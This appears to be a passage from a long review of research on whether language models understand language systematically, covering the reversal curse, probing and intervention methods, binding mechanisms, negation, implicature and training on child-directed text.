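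Wilson and Frank trained models including BERT, GPT-2 and small versions of Llama, OLMo and Pythia further on active sentences with the made-up verb "blorked". Every model then did worse on the passives than on the actives. The results were similar when the sentences had buildings blorking vehicles, which gives the verb a meaning a little like "sheltered". The 40 people whose results the researchers analysed did as well on the passives as on the actives. The researchers had excluded another 16 people, mostly because they hadn't learned the active pattern well enough.

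When the researchers then gave the models a version in which people blorked drinks, BERT showed no reliable drop, and Llama did better on the passives than on the actives. The researchers conclude that these models can use a new verb in the passive when it resembles a verb they already know, such as "drink" or "sip", whereas people can do so from the form of the sentence alone. If that is right, the models have learned something less general than the rule "the one who blorks comes after 'by'".

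None of these models had more than 2.8 billion weights, and the results for questions about red and blue men show how much can change between 8 billion and 32 billion. The training may also have put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers fine-tuned them on a narrow set of active sentences until they stopped improving. This could have taught the models where the nouns go in those sentences at the expense of what they knew about passives. Putting the active sentences in a large model's prompt, without changing its weights, would match the human task more closely.

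## Why can a model learn "A is B" and miss "B is A"?

A model that can tell who punched whom in a sentence may still show the reversal curse. It might learn in training that Anna is Tom's teacher but be unable to answer when asked who Anna's pupil is.

### The original experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then trained GPT-3 further on short sentences about these celebrities. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

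| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Where the models scored zero, they showed no sign of partial learning either. Given a description that had appeared only after a name in training, they assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one from the set. The training text also included facts about 30 celebrities in both orders, to show the models that such facts are reversible, but this didn't help, and neither did using larger models or more data.

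The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted one right answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the pairs included only parents it had already named correctly. OpenAI might also have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama base models showed the same pattern.

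### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The same GPT-3 models could almost always reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. After three solved examples, even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, answered at least 96% of questions correctly in each direction. So the models could understand the sentence and draw the conclusion, and the reversal curse affects what they can retrieve from their weights.

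A fact is easier to reverse when it is in the prompt, because the model can attend to the whole sentence as it answers. It can find the film's title and copy the name beside it, whichever came first. When the fact is stored only in the weights, the question has to activate the right name through connections already set in training.

Not every model can reverse a fact in its prompt, but a model can learn to. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 preferred the wrong name when it had to reverse a statement about a father and son in its prompt. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with statements such as "A is the father of B", followed by "B is the son of". It completed 6% of them correctly. After further training on 50,000 sets of invented facts stated in both directions,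 it completed 99% correctly for people not in its training data.

### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Suppose a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When it predicts the title, it has already read the name, so the training algorithm strengthens the connection from name to title. When it predicts the name, it hasn't read the title, so the algorithm never corrects it for failing to produce the name after the title.

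*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leads to the reversal curse in a simple one-layer transformer. The model's attention gives every word equal weight, and the model represents "wife" with the same numbers as "husband" but with opposite signs. Everything it learns is in one matrix, with a column for each word in the question and a row for each possible answer. To answer a question, the model adds up the columns for the question's words and picks the answer with the highest total.

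Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Many matrices would give the right answers. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards one that separates right answers from wrong ones with the smallest weights, by a particular measure of size. For these two couples, the result is proportional to this:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
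|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice's husband", the model adds the first and last columns. Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else gets −3, so the answer is right. For "Bob's wife", it subtracts the "husband" column from Bob's column. Alice and Carol both get 2, while Bob and Dan get −2. The model has learned that the answer should be one of the wives, but not which one.

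Answering the reversed question depends on the top-right block of the matrix, where Bob and Dan are in the question and Alice and Carol are the possible answers. Bob and Dan never appeared in a training question, so nonzero numbers there would make the matrix larger without improving the fit. The theorem shows that, for any number of couples, the correct wife never scores higher than the others.

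### The identity bridge

To fix this, Ma and colleagues add sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which matrix is smallest. For each couple, three entries now have to favour the right answer: Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, and Bob to Bob. The smallest matrix that meets these requirements also favours the fourth, Bob to Alice. In the example with two couples, Alice then scores about 5 higher than Carol as Bob's wife on the table's scale. The right answers to the training questions lead by at least 12.

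The researchers tried this remedy on a Llama model with a billion weights, using 100 randomly matched pairs of names. When the model was trained on the forward facts alone, its accuracy on reversed questions was about zero. The remedy raised it to around 50%, both for husbands and wives and for parents and children.

This took a lot of adjustment. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work in the real model, so the researchers replaced it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They also repeated each forward fact six times. Even then, the model sometimes copied the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were numbers of one token each, but only 10% when the names were three tokens long. The new sentence is true whoever Alice's husband is, so it doesn't reveal the answer. But it trains the model to give Alice's name in answer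 to a question about a wife, which is much of what the forward facts lacked.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT to fill in hidden words in sentences about the invented celebrities. It then answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. When they never hid the part of the fact that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. So even a model that reads in both directions, as BERT does, has to practise predicting that part.

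### One person with two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the failure comes from how transformers represent people and things. A model recognizes a name in the question in its lower layers, but forms the name it will produce in its upper layers. Mary Stone may be represented differently in the two places, so what the model learns about her as a subject may be unavailable when she is the answer.

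They also suspect that the representations of different people interfere with each other. Suppose "Tom Smith" activates units 1 and 2 in a layer, and "Tom Stone" activates units 2 and 3, all equally strongly. If training adjusts the connections from units 2 and 3 to correct Tom Stone's representation, Tom Smith's representation moves half as far in the same direction, because the two names share unit 2.

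To test this, Wang and Sun gave every person and relation a single symbol. They trained ordinary transformers on both directions of the facts about most of the people, but on only one direction of each fact about the rest. The models learned to reverse the remaining facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. When Wang and Sun gave people two-token names instead, every ordinary transformer got 0%.

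This shows that predicting from left to right doesn't by itself make reversal impossible. It doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' theorem, which covers only models that have seen no reversed facts. Their results with names of different lengths also fit Wang and Sun's account, since a longer name makes it harder for a model to connect the name it reads with the name it produces.

Wang and Sun then changed the design so that the model predicts the internal representation of the answer instead of the tokens of the name. The target comes from the same layers that process names in the question, which encourages the model to represent a person the same way in the question and the answer. A small version scored 0.864, but a version with many more layers scored 0.230. They attribute the drop to interference that builds up from layer to layer. Performance also got worse when more people shared a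 first name or surname.

A memory layer that gave each name nearly its own representation improved the scores considerably. Widening the ordinary layers helped only a little, even when it added about as many weights. But the memory layer didn't help a standard transformer that predicted tokens, so inconsistency seems to be the first obstacle. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution depends on knowing in advance where in the network the representations are, and on each name belonging to one person. A general language model can't rely on either condition.

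### How much of the effect remains?

The curse still appears when researchers teach a newer model new facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities. It couldn't produce the names from the descriptions, even with 16 attempts. They then trained it to reason before answering, which helped somewhat. In one successful case, when asked about a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed celebrities one by one, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those who didn't match. It was still going from name to description, the direction it had learned, so this method works only if the model lists the right name. Its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and putting the facts in the prompt worked much better.

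For facts from ordinary pretraining, the difference is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, looking only at facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these when the question followed the order in the text and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. The difference may have changed in newer models.

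These results don't show that GPT-5 learned to reverse facts it had read in only one order. The web describes well-known facts in both orders, so the model may have learned each direction separately. Golovneva and colleagues point out that even a model trained on the entire internet will have trouble with rare facts, because many of them appear too rarely.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models store the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it. A simpler explanation is that the options let the model answer using only the forward fact. If the question is who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall where they first played. Gemini used forward facts in the same way when it checked its list of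 celebrities.

### Does the curse count against systematicity?

A model shouldn't reverse every "A is B" sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that exchanging A and B doesn't always give a valid conclusion. If Daphne Barrington is a director, she still isn't always the answer to "Who is a director?" The original failures are still errors, though, because each description there was meant to fit only one person.

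Models that fail at reversal can still learn how relations such as "father" and "son" are connected. Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time in the best case. This requires knowing that the relations are inverses, but A still comes before B, as in the training sentence. The models did far worse when they had to produce A from B. They had the same trouble with "friend", which means the same in both directions, so the order of the names was the main problem.

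People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards, and experiments with memorized sequences show a similar difference. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people do as badly as the models, which had learned nothing in the reverse direction. Reciting a sequence backwards is also a different task from naming the director of a film.

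More importantly, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about which thoughts a person can have, not which facts they can recall. Someone who can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can still understand the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". A model can too, judging by how well it uses such a sentence in its prompt. The reversal curse is therefore weak evidence against systematic understanding.

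It is better evidence about how models store facts. A symbolic database can keep one record of a marriage and look it up from either spouse. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign of a shared record, even in models they had trained to answer in both directions. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish these pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The probe could have missed a more complicated connection, but the results suggest that these models had learned two separate entries. Their memory would then resemble the lookup table for the language of four sentences, where deleting one entry leaves its reverse in place.

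## What do probes find inside the models?

A model that correctly identifies agents or implicatures might be combining reusable parts, or it might be using something closer to a lookup table. To find out which, researchers either train a probe to read information from the model's hidden states, or change those states and observe what the model does next.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives each possible label a score by multiplying every number in the hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

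probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A has a row of weights for each label, and b holds a constant for each label. Softmax is a function that makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1. With only two labels, the formula reduces to one score and one probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Suppose a probe has to tell agents from patients, and each hidden state has only two numbers. After training, the probe's weights w are (2, −1) and its constant b is −1. In "the tiger punched the panther", suppose the hidden state for "tiger" is (2, 1). The score is 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, so the probability that the tiger is the agent is 88%. If the hidden state for "panther" is (1, 2), the score is 2×1 − 1×2 − 1 = −1. The probability that the panther is the agent is then 27%, so the probe labels it the patient.

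The researcher then tests the trained probe on new sentences. If the probe does well, the hidden states differ consistently between agents and patients. If it does badly, the hidden states may still contain the information, but in a form that doesn't let a single cut-off separate agents from patients.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If "chef" is always the agent in the probe's training sentences, the probe can learn to output "agent" for "chef", even if the hidden state contains nothing about roles.

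Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, using 45 labels such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might have label 7 every time it appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by memorizing them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

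| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because a probe can more easily identify the word from it.

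A review of research on models' internal workings, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe got 74.5% of random labels right, which made it look like the least selective in the study, but another test pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to a faulty assumption that hidden states can't contain information about random labels. This explanation seems right, since each label depends on the word and hidden states usually record the word. Shuffling the labels so that the word doesn't predict them avoids the problem. When *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks that had to track whether a count was odd or even, the control probes stayed at 50%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%.

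Even when a model's hidden states contain information, the model may not use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on problems built from a few underlying variables. A probe could recover the variables from the transformer's hidden states, but the transformer still failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the variables directly. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the networks with the most readable hidden states also generalized best.

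### Changing the hidden states

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers stop the model partway through, change a hidden state or the output of an attention head, and let the remaining layers finish. They might copy in the hidden state from a different sentence, or add a list of numbers that should turn an agent into a patient. If the answer changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model uses that information. When Kou and colleagues cut off models' reasoning, they intervened on the written text instead of the hidden states.

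Removing information from a model is less conclusive than replacing it, because the model may contain several copies and can behave the same after a researcher deletes one. *Refit the Probe* similarly states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

### Early probes for roles

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) were among the first to probe language models for thematic roles, in *What do you learn from context?*. Given "Mary pushed John", the probe received the hidden states for "pushed" and "John" and had to label John as the one pushed. It did not receive the hidden state for "Mary", so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from those two hidden states.

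The researchers tested four models, including BERT and the first GPT, on roles and seven other kinds of label. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the numbers that represent each word before the model uses any context. Context helped a great deal with grammatical labels but comparatively little with labels about meaning.

These results can't show whether the models tracked roles independently of plausibility. The sentences came from ordinary text, where "strawberry ice cream" after "eat" is almost certainly what someone ate. The probe was also a two-layer network, the type that Hewitt and Liang later found good at memorizing. Tenney and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the models' predictions.

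### How models bind items in a prompt

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) did make such changes in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave LLaMA, a base model with 30 billion weights, prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. To answer, the model has to match each person with the right country.

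Their hypothesis was that the model adds a marker to each hidden state. "Alice" and "France" get the marker for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get the marker for the second. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same marker as Bob. They tested this by swapping the markers:

1. They gave the model many two-person prompts and recorded the hidden states for the first and second country in each.
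2. They averaged the hidden states for the first countries, did the same for the second ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Because the countries varied at random, this mostly cancelled them out and left the difference between the two markers.
3. In a new prompt, they added this difference to the hidden states for "France" and subtracted it from those for "Thailand". France should now have Bob's marker, and Thailand should have Alice's.
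4. They asked where Alice lives. A model that matches markers should now favour Bangkok over Paris.

The table shows how often the model gave the answer that was correct according to the original prompt. The score compared only the two possible cities, so 0% means the model always favoured the wrong one.

| Change to the hidden states | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
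| Swap the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's markers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random change to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping either set of markers reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them, which is strong evidence that the model uses the markers. The markers also worked outside the task they came from. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the model was 71% accurate when its markers were replaced with ones from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for markers from the original task and 31% for random replacements. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

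Smolensky needed to multiply words by roles because he stored a whole sentence in one grid. A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every token, so adding a marker is enough to show which tokens belong together. But as Vegner and colleagues point out, the subjects and objects in these prompts can't trade places, since France can't live in Alice. The experiment shows that the model can keep two facts apart, which is necessary for systematicity, but it doesn't test whether the model distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

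### Longer lists need more than one method

The markers might record little more than the order of the pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough in longer lists. They used nine post-trained models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

One of their examples uses two prompts. The first states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieved its answer, and copied it into the first. The model's new answer reveals what that hidden state contained:

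- "Jam" means it contained a position, since Ann comes second in the second prompt and jam comes second in the first.
- "Ale" means it contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first prompt.
- "Pie" means it contained a pointer to the answer itself.
- "Tea" means the copying had no effect.

In lists of 20 items, a small Gemma model relied on position for items near the beginning and end. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others were for nearby items. The model relied more on the name and the pointer there. A formula combining all three methods matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely.

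These models need a pointer, even though they can look up a name, because they read from left to right. When they process "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", they haven't reached "tea", so the hidden state for "Tim" can't record what he loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "tea" first and follow a pointer back to Tim. To check that this was a pointer, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the first. Copying the hidden state no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer. When they copied it from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the model answered "cod".

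So the models do bind items, but less uniformly than a symbol system would. They are less reliable in the middle of a list, whereas a database retrieves the tenth entry as reliably as the first. How they retrieve an item also depends on its position.

### Variables in a large model

In the prompts about people and food, each word could fill only one kind of slot. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used patterns that any word can fill. A prompt might contain "lamp rope lamp" and "fish door fish", followed by "cloud shoe". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "cloud". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "shoe". Llama 3 70B completed 95% of these patterns correctly with randomly chosen words.

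Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to perform different steps of the same task. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Later heads find the word that fills that place in the unfinished example, much as a program looks up the value of a variable.

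To separate the mark from the word, the researchers compared examples such as "lamp rope lamp" and "rope lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the output of the early heads from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the pattern of the prompt the output came from, even though the word at that point was the same. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads to get the same effect.

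This shows that the model uses something like variables in this task, though the interventions covered only 20 prompts at a time. The variables aren't completely abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.

A and B here are positions in a repeating pattern, so a model could handle them without being able to identify agents and patients. The attention head that Denning and colleagues describe in BERT tracks something closer to thematic roles, but they did not test whether BERT uses it.

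### A small network traced step by step

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a small transformer solves problems like the ones in Lake and Baroni's colour language. One prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink. It also gives the example "B S D = pink blue pink" and asks for "A S B". The network works out the answer in three stages:

1. It replaces the colours in the example with positions. Pink comes from D, the third symbol, and blue comes from B, the first. The pattern is therefore third, first, third.
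2. It links the same positions to the new symbols. In "A S B", the first symbol is A, which is red, and the third is B, which is blue.
3. It follows the pattern with the new colours and produces blue, red, blue.

To check this account, the researchers swapped the position information for A and B inside the network. The main attention head behind the output switched to the colour for the swapped position, as predicted. Random shuffles of the position information did not shift the head's attention systematically. The swap reduced the network's accuracy only from 94% to 76%, because other heads did the same job. Removing any single head made little difference, so an experiment that only removed heads one at a time could have missed the mechanism.

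Linear probes would have been misleading too. Probes trained to identify which function a symbol such as S stood for did no better than chance. Apparently, the network copies the pattern from the example whenever it's needed instead of storing a separate representation of the function.

This comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since the network separates positions from the symbols that fill them. But when the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance. A larger version of the network used similar heads. Tang and colleagues leave open whether language models trained on ordinary text work this way.

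### Negation in behaviour and in hidden states

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested both models' behaviour and their hidden states. They gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten solved examples followed by a sentence with a new combination of words. The model had to find either the negating word or the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", these are "not" and "call customer service often".

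GPT-J found the negating word 62.0% of the time and Qwen3 64.3%, no better than a simple baseline's 64.7%. Qwen3 correctly wrote out the words that the negation affects for 76.0% of the sentences, but when it had to give only the last of those words, it was right 32.6% of the time. Both models scored zero when they had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. If a model reliably understood which words "not" affects, its accuracy should depend less on the answer format, although marking each word also requires careful counting.

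The researchers extracted what the models had learned from the ten examples as a single list of numbers. They added this list to the hidden states for a new prompt without examples, or used a related method that replaces a hidden state. With these methods, GPT-J found the negating word in up to about 90% of the sentences and Qwen3 in up to about 80%, counting only sentences the models had got right with examples. The models found the affected words in between 0% and 50%.

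The result shows that a compact internal signal can make a model search for "not". It is weaker evidence about how the model represents negation, because the signal came from examples of a search task. A model could interpret "the cat didn't chase the dog" correctly without storing the instruction "copy the words that 'not' affects" in a form that researchers can transfer. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test as much as a lack of systematicity.

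### Scalar implicatures in hidden states

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026), a second study of scalar implicature, looked for the inference from "some" to "not all" in the hidden states of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Cho took 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words and had GPT-4o write sets of three sentences for each pair. One set consists of "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and with "not all" in place of "some".

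Cho extracted the hidden states for each sentence and subtracted those for "all" from those for "not all" to get a direction from the stronger statement to its denial. Cho then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden states for "some", a method called steering. The result counted as pragmatic if its cosine similarity to the hidden states for "not all" was higher than to those for "all".

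Without steering, few sentences counted as pragmatic. Steering every sentence by the same amount greatly increased the number in all four models, but it removed the differences between word pairs. The correlation between the pairs' scores before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. Cho then sorted the pairs into five grades by how strongly the weaker word should suggest that the stronger one is false, and steered the higher grades more. The correlations rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the hidden states encode human-like variation in the strength of the inference.

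The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. Cho created the variation by choosing how far to steer each grade, so finding it in the results is unsurprising. Lower grades also moved less, which by itself would preserve more of their original order. Comparing the unsteered hidden states with people's judgments would have been a more direct test. The grades are questionable too. "Warm" and "hot" are in the second-highest grade, although the article gives "warm" as a word that rarely suggests "not hot".

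Even the overall increase has a simple explanation, since moving a hidden state in the direction of "not all" usually makes it more similar to "not all". Cho may also have found a direction for negation rather than implicature, because "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" differs from the sentence with "all" by the word "not".

Cho changed copies of the extracted hidden states but, unlike Feng and Steinhardt, did not let the models continue from them. The study therefore can't show that a model uses this direction when it interprets "some". To test that, a researcher could steer the model along this direction while it reads "Some students passed" and see whether it becomes more likely to continue with a sentence about the students who failed. The effect should be stronger than that of adding negation, and it should weaken when the speaker has marked only half the papers.

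### When the structure appears during training

Most of these experiments examined fully trained models. Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping markers worked more reliably in larger models, but comparing models of different sizes doesn't show when the markers develop during training.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers about the size of the smallest GPT-2 only on ABA and ABB patterns of arbitrary tokens, and followed them through training. To test for variables, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the two patterns at the last token of the example. They added this difference to the hidden state or subtracted it to turn one pattern into the other, and counted how often the network's answer changed to match the new pattern.

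When networks first reached 95% accuracy, the intervention worked nearly every time with 500 or more different tokens, only 5% of the time with 100, and never with 50. The networks with 100 or 50 tokens were already solving new problems, apparently by using simple statistics about the tokens. When Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off, the intervention succeeded much more often. So a network can behave correctly well before it develops the variables, and this change can't be detected from its accuracy.

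The networks also lacked some of the machinery that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They developed the early heads that mark a word as an A or a B, but applied the pattern differently. And because they were not trained on English sentences, experiments on them can't show when a language model develops variables, or whether it also starts with a simpler method. The Pythia models, which Feng and Steinhardt included in their comparison, would be good models to test because their developers released copies saved during pretraining. Repeating the marker swap on those copies would show whether binding appears before, with or after the ability to answer the questions.

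## How much comes from the text and how much from the network?

Researchers separate the effects of the text and the network by training small models from scratch and changing one thing at a time. If they train copies of one network on different texts and only some copies acquire an ability, the difference comes from the text. If they train different networks on the same text, any consistent difference comes from the networks. In careful experiments, they also train several copies of each model with different random starting weights.

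Keeping the network the same and varying the text is called controlled rearing, a term that *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) also uses. The term is an analogy to raising animals in surroundings the experimenter has chosen, which nobody could do with children.

### Ten times more text

Askari and colleagues varied both the text and the network. They used GPT-4 to expand a 25-item test for children to 2,250 items and checked the results by hand. Each item is a question with two replies, one of which breaks a conversational maxim. The maxims are Grice's, except that Quantity is split in two, Manner is left out and politeness is added. A model gets an item right if it gives the cooperative reply the higher average probability per token, so guessing would score 50%.

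They tested four network designs, training one version of each on up to 10 million words and another on up to 100 million. The table shows the average score across the four designs, along with scores for children and for OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Maxim | 10 million words | 100 million words | 3 trillion tokens | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give enough information | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
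| Leave out redundant information | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |
| Overall | 58% | 65% | 79% | 86% |

Training on more text improved models most at judging how much information to give, and barely improved them at politeness. A GPT-2 trained on only 10 million words had the highest politeness score of any model, 80%.

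The network's design also mattered. With ten times more text, GPT-2 rose from 65% to 70% overall and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose from 50% to 58%, so the gap between the two designs was larger than the effect of the extra text. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. GPT-2 predicts a reply from left to right, which gives the reply's probability directly. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers had to approximate the probability by hiding tokens.

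OLMo's lead is harder to interpret, because OLMo has a billion weights and was trained on a different mixture of text. The comparison with children is weaker still. Their scores come from a 1996 study of eight children, with an average age between six and seven, who each answered five questions per maxim. Their 58% for giving enough information is 23 correct answers out of 40. The children also had a different task, saying which of two puppets had given the silly answer.

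Feng and colleagues trained models on much less text, using transcripts of recordings from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 tokens for one family to 725,000 for another. When choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, GPT-2 averaged 55% after training on a single family's transcripts and 67% after training on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of everyday world knowledge, it scored about 50% in both cases, which is chance.

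Feng and colleagues didn't test pragmatic inference, but many implicatures, such as the one about gloves and fingerprints, depend on world knowledge. Models trained on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge. The content of the training text may therefore matter as well as its length.

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) found almost no benefit from more text. The benchmark has 11 questions, written by GPT-5.2, for each of 19 reasoning tasks from child psychology, such as predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words got 109 of the 209 questions right, and one trained on 100 million got 112. Results on single tasks were erratic. On learning which things cause which, the model trained on less text got nine of 11 right and the other got two. Eleven questions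 are too few to show much about any particular ability, but the overall result is a reason not to assume that the gains on Grice's maxims extend to reasoning in general.

### What parents repeat

A child who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "look at the dax" will usually take "dax" to mean the unfamiliar object. This bias, called mutual exclusivity, appears at around 17 months. One pragmatic explanation is that the child infers that a speaker who meant the dog would have said "dog", much as a listener infers "not all" from "some".

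Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, looked for this bias in 45 small models with GPT-2's design, trained on about 4 million words of American speech to young children. The models came in three sizes, with three lengths of training and five random starts for each combination. In the main test, which used familiar words, the models read "there is a ball and a cup. this is a", with or without "that is a ball" between the two sentences. A listener who expects different objects to have different names should find "ball" less likely when the extra sentence is included.

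The models did the opposite. In every combination of model size and training, the extra sentence made "ball" more likely on 85% to 100% of the items. The word typically became about 1.8 times as likely in the largest models with the longest training, and up to 4.4 times as likely in smaller ones. The effect weakened as models got better at predicting text, but never reversed. The largest model had only 33.5 million weights, so a much larger one might behave differently.

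Cacioli also tested invented words. On average, the models gave the answer expected from mutual exclusivity on 2.7 of 8 items. This rose to 6 of 8 when Cacioli removed the familiar object from the description, although there was no longer a named object to rule out. The models were apparently just more likely to produce an invented word after reading another one. Anyone who tested only the shorter description might have concluded that the models had the bias.

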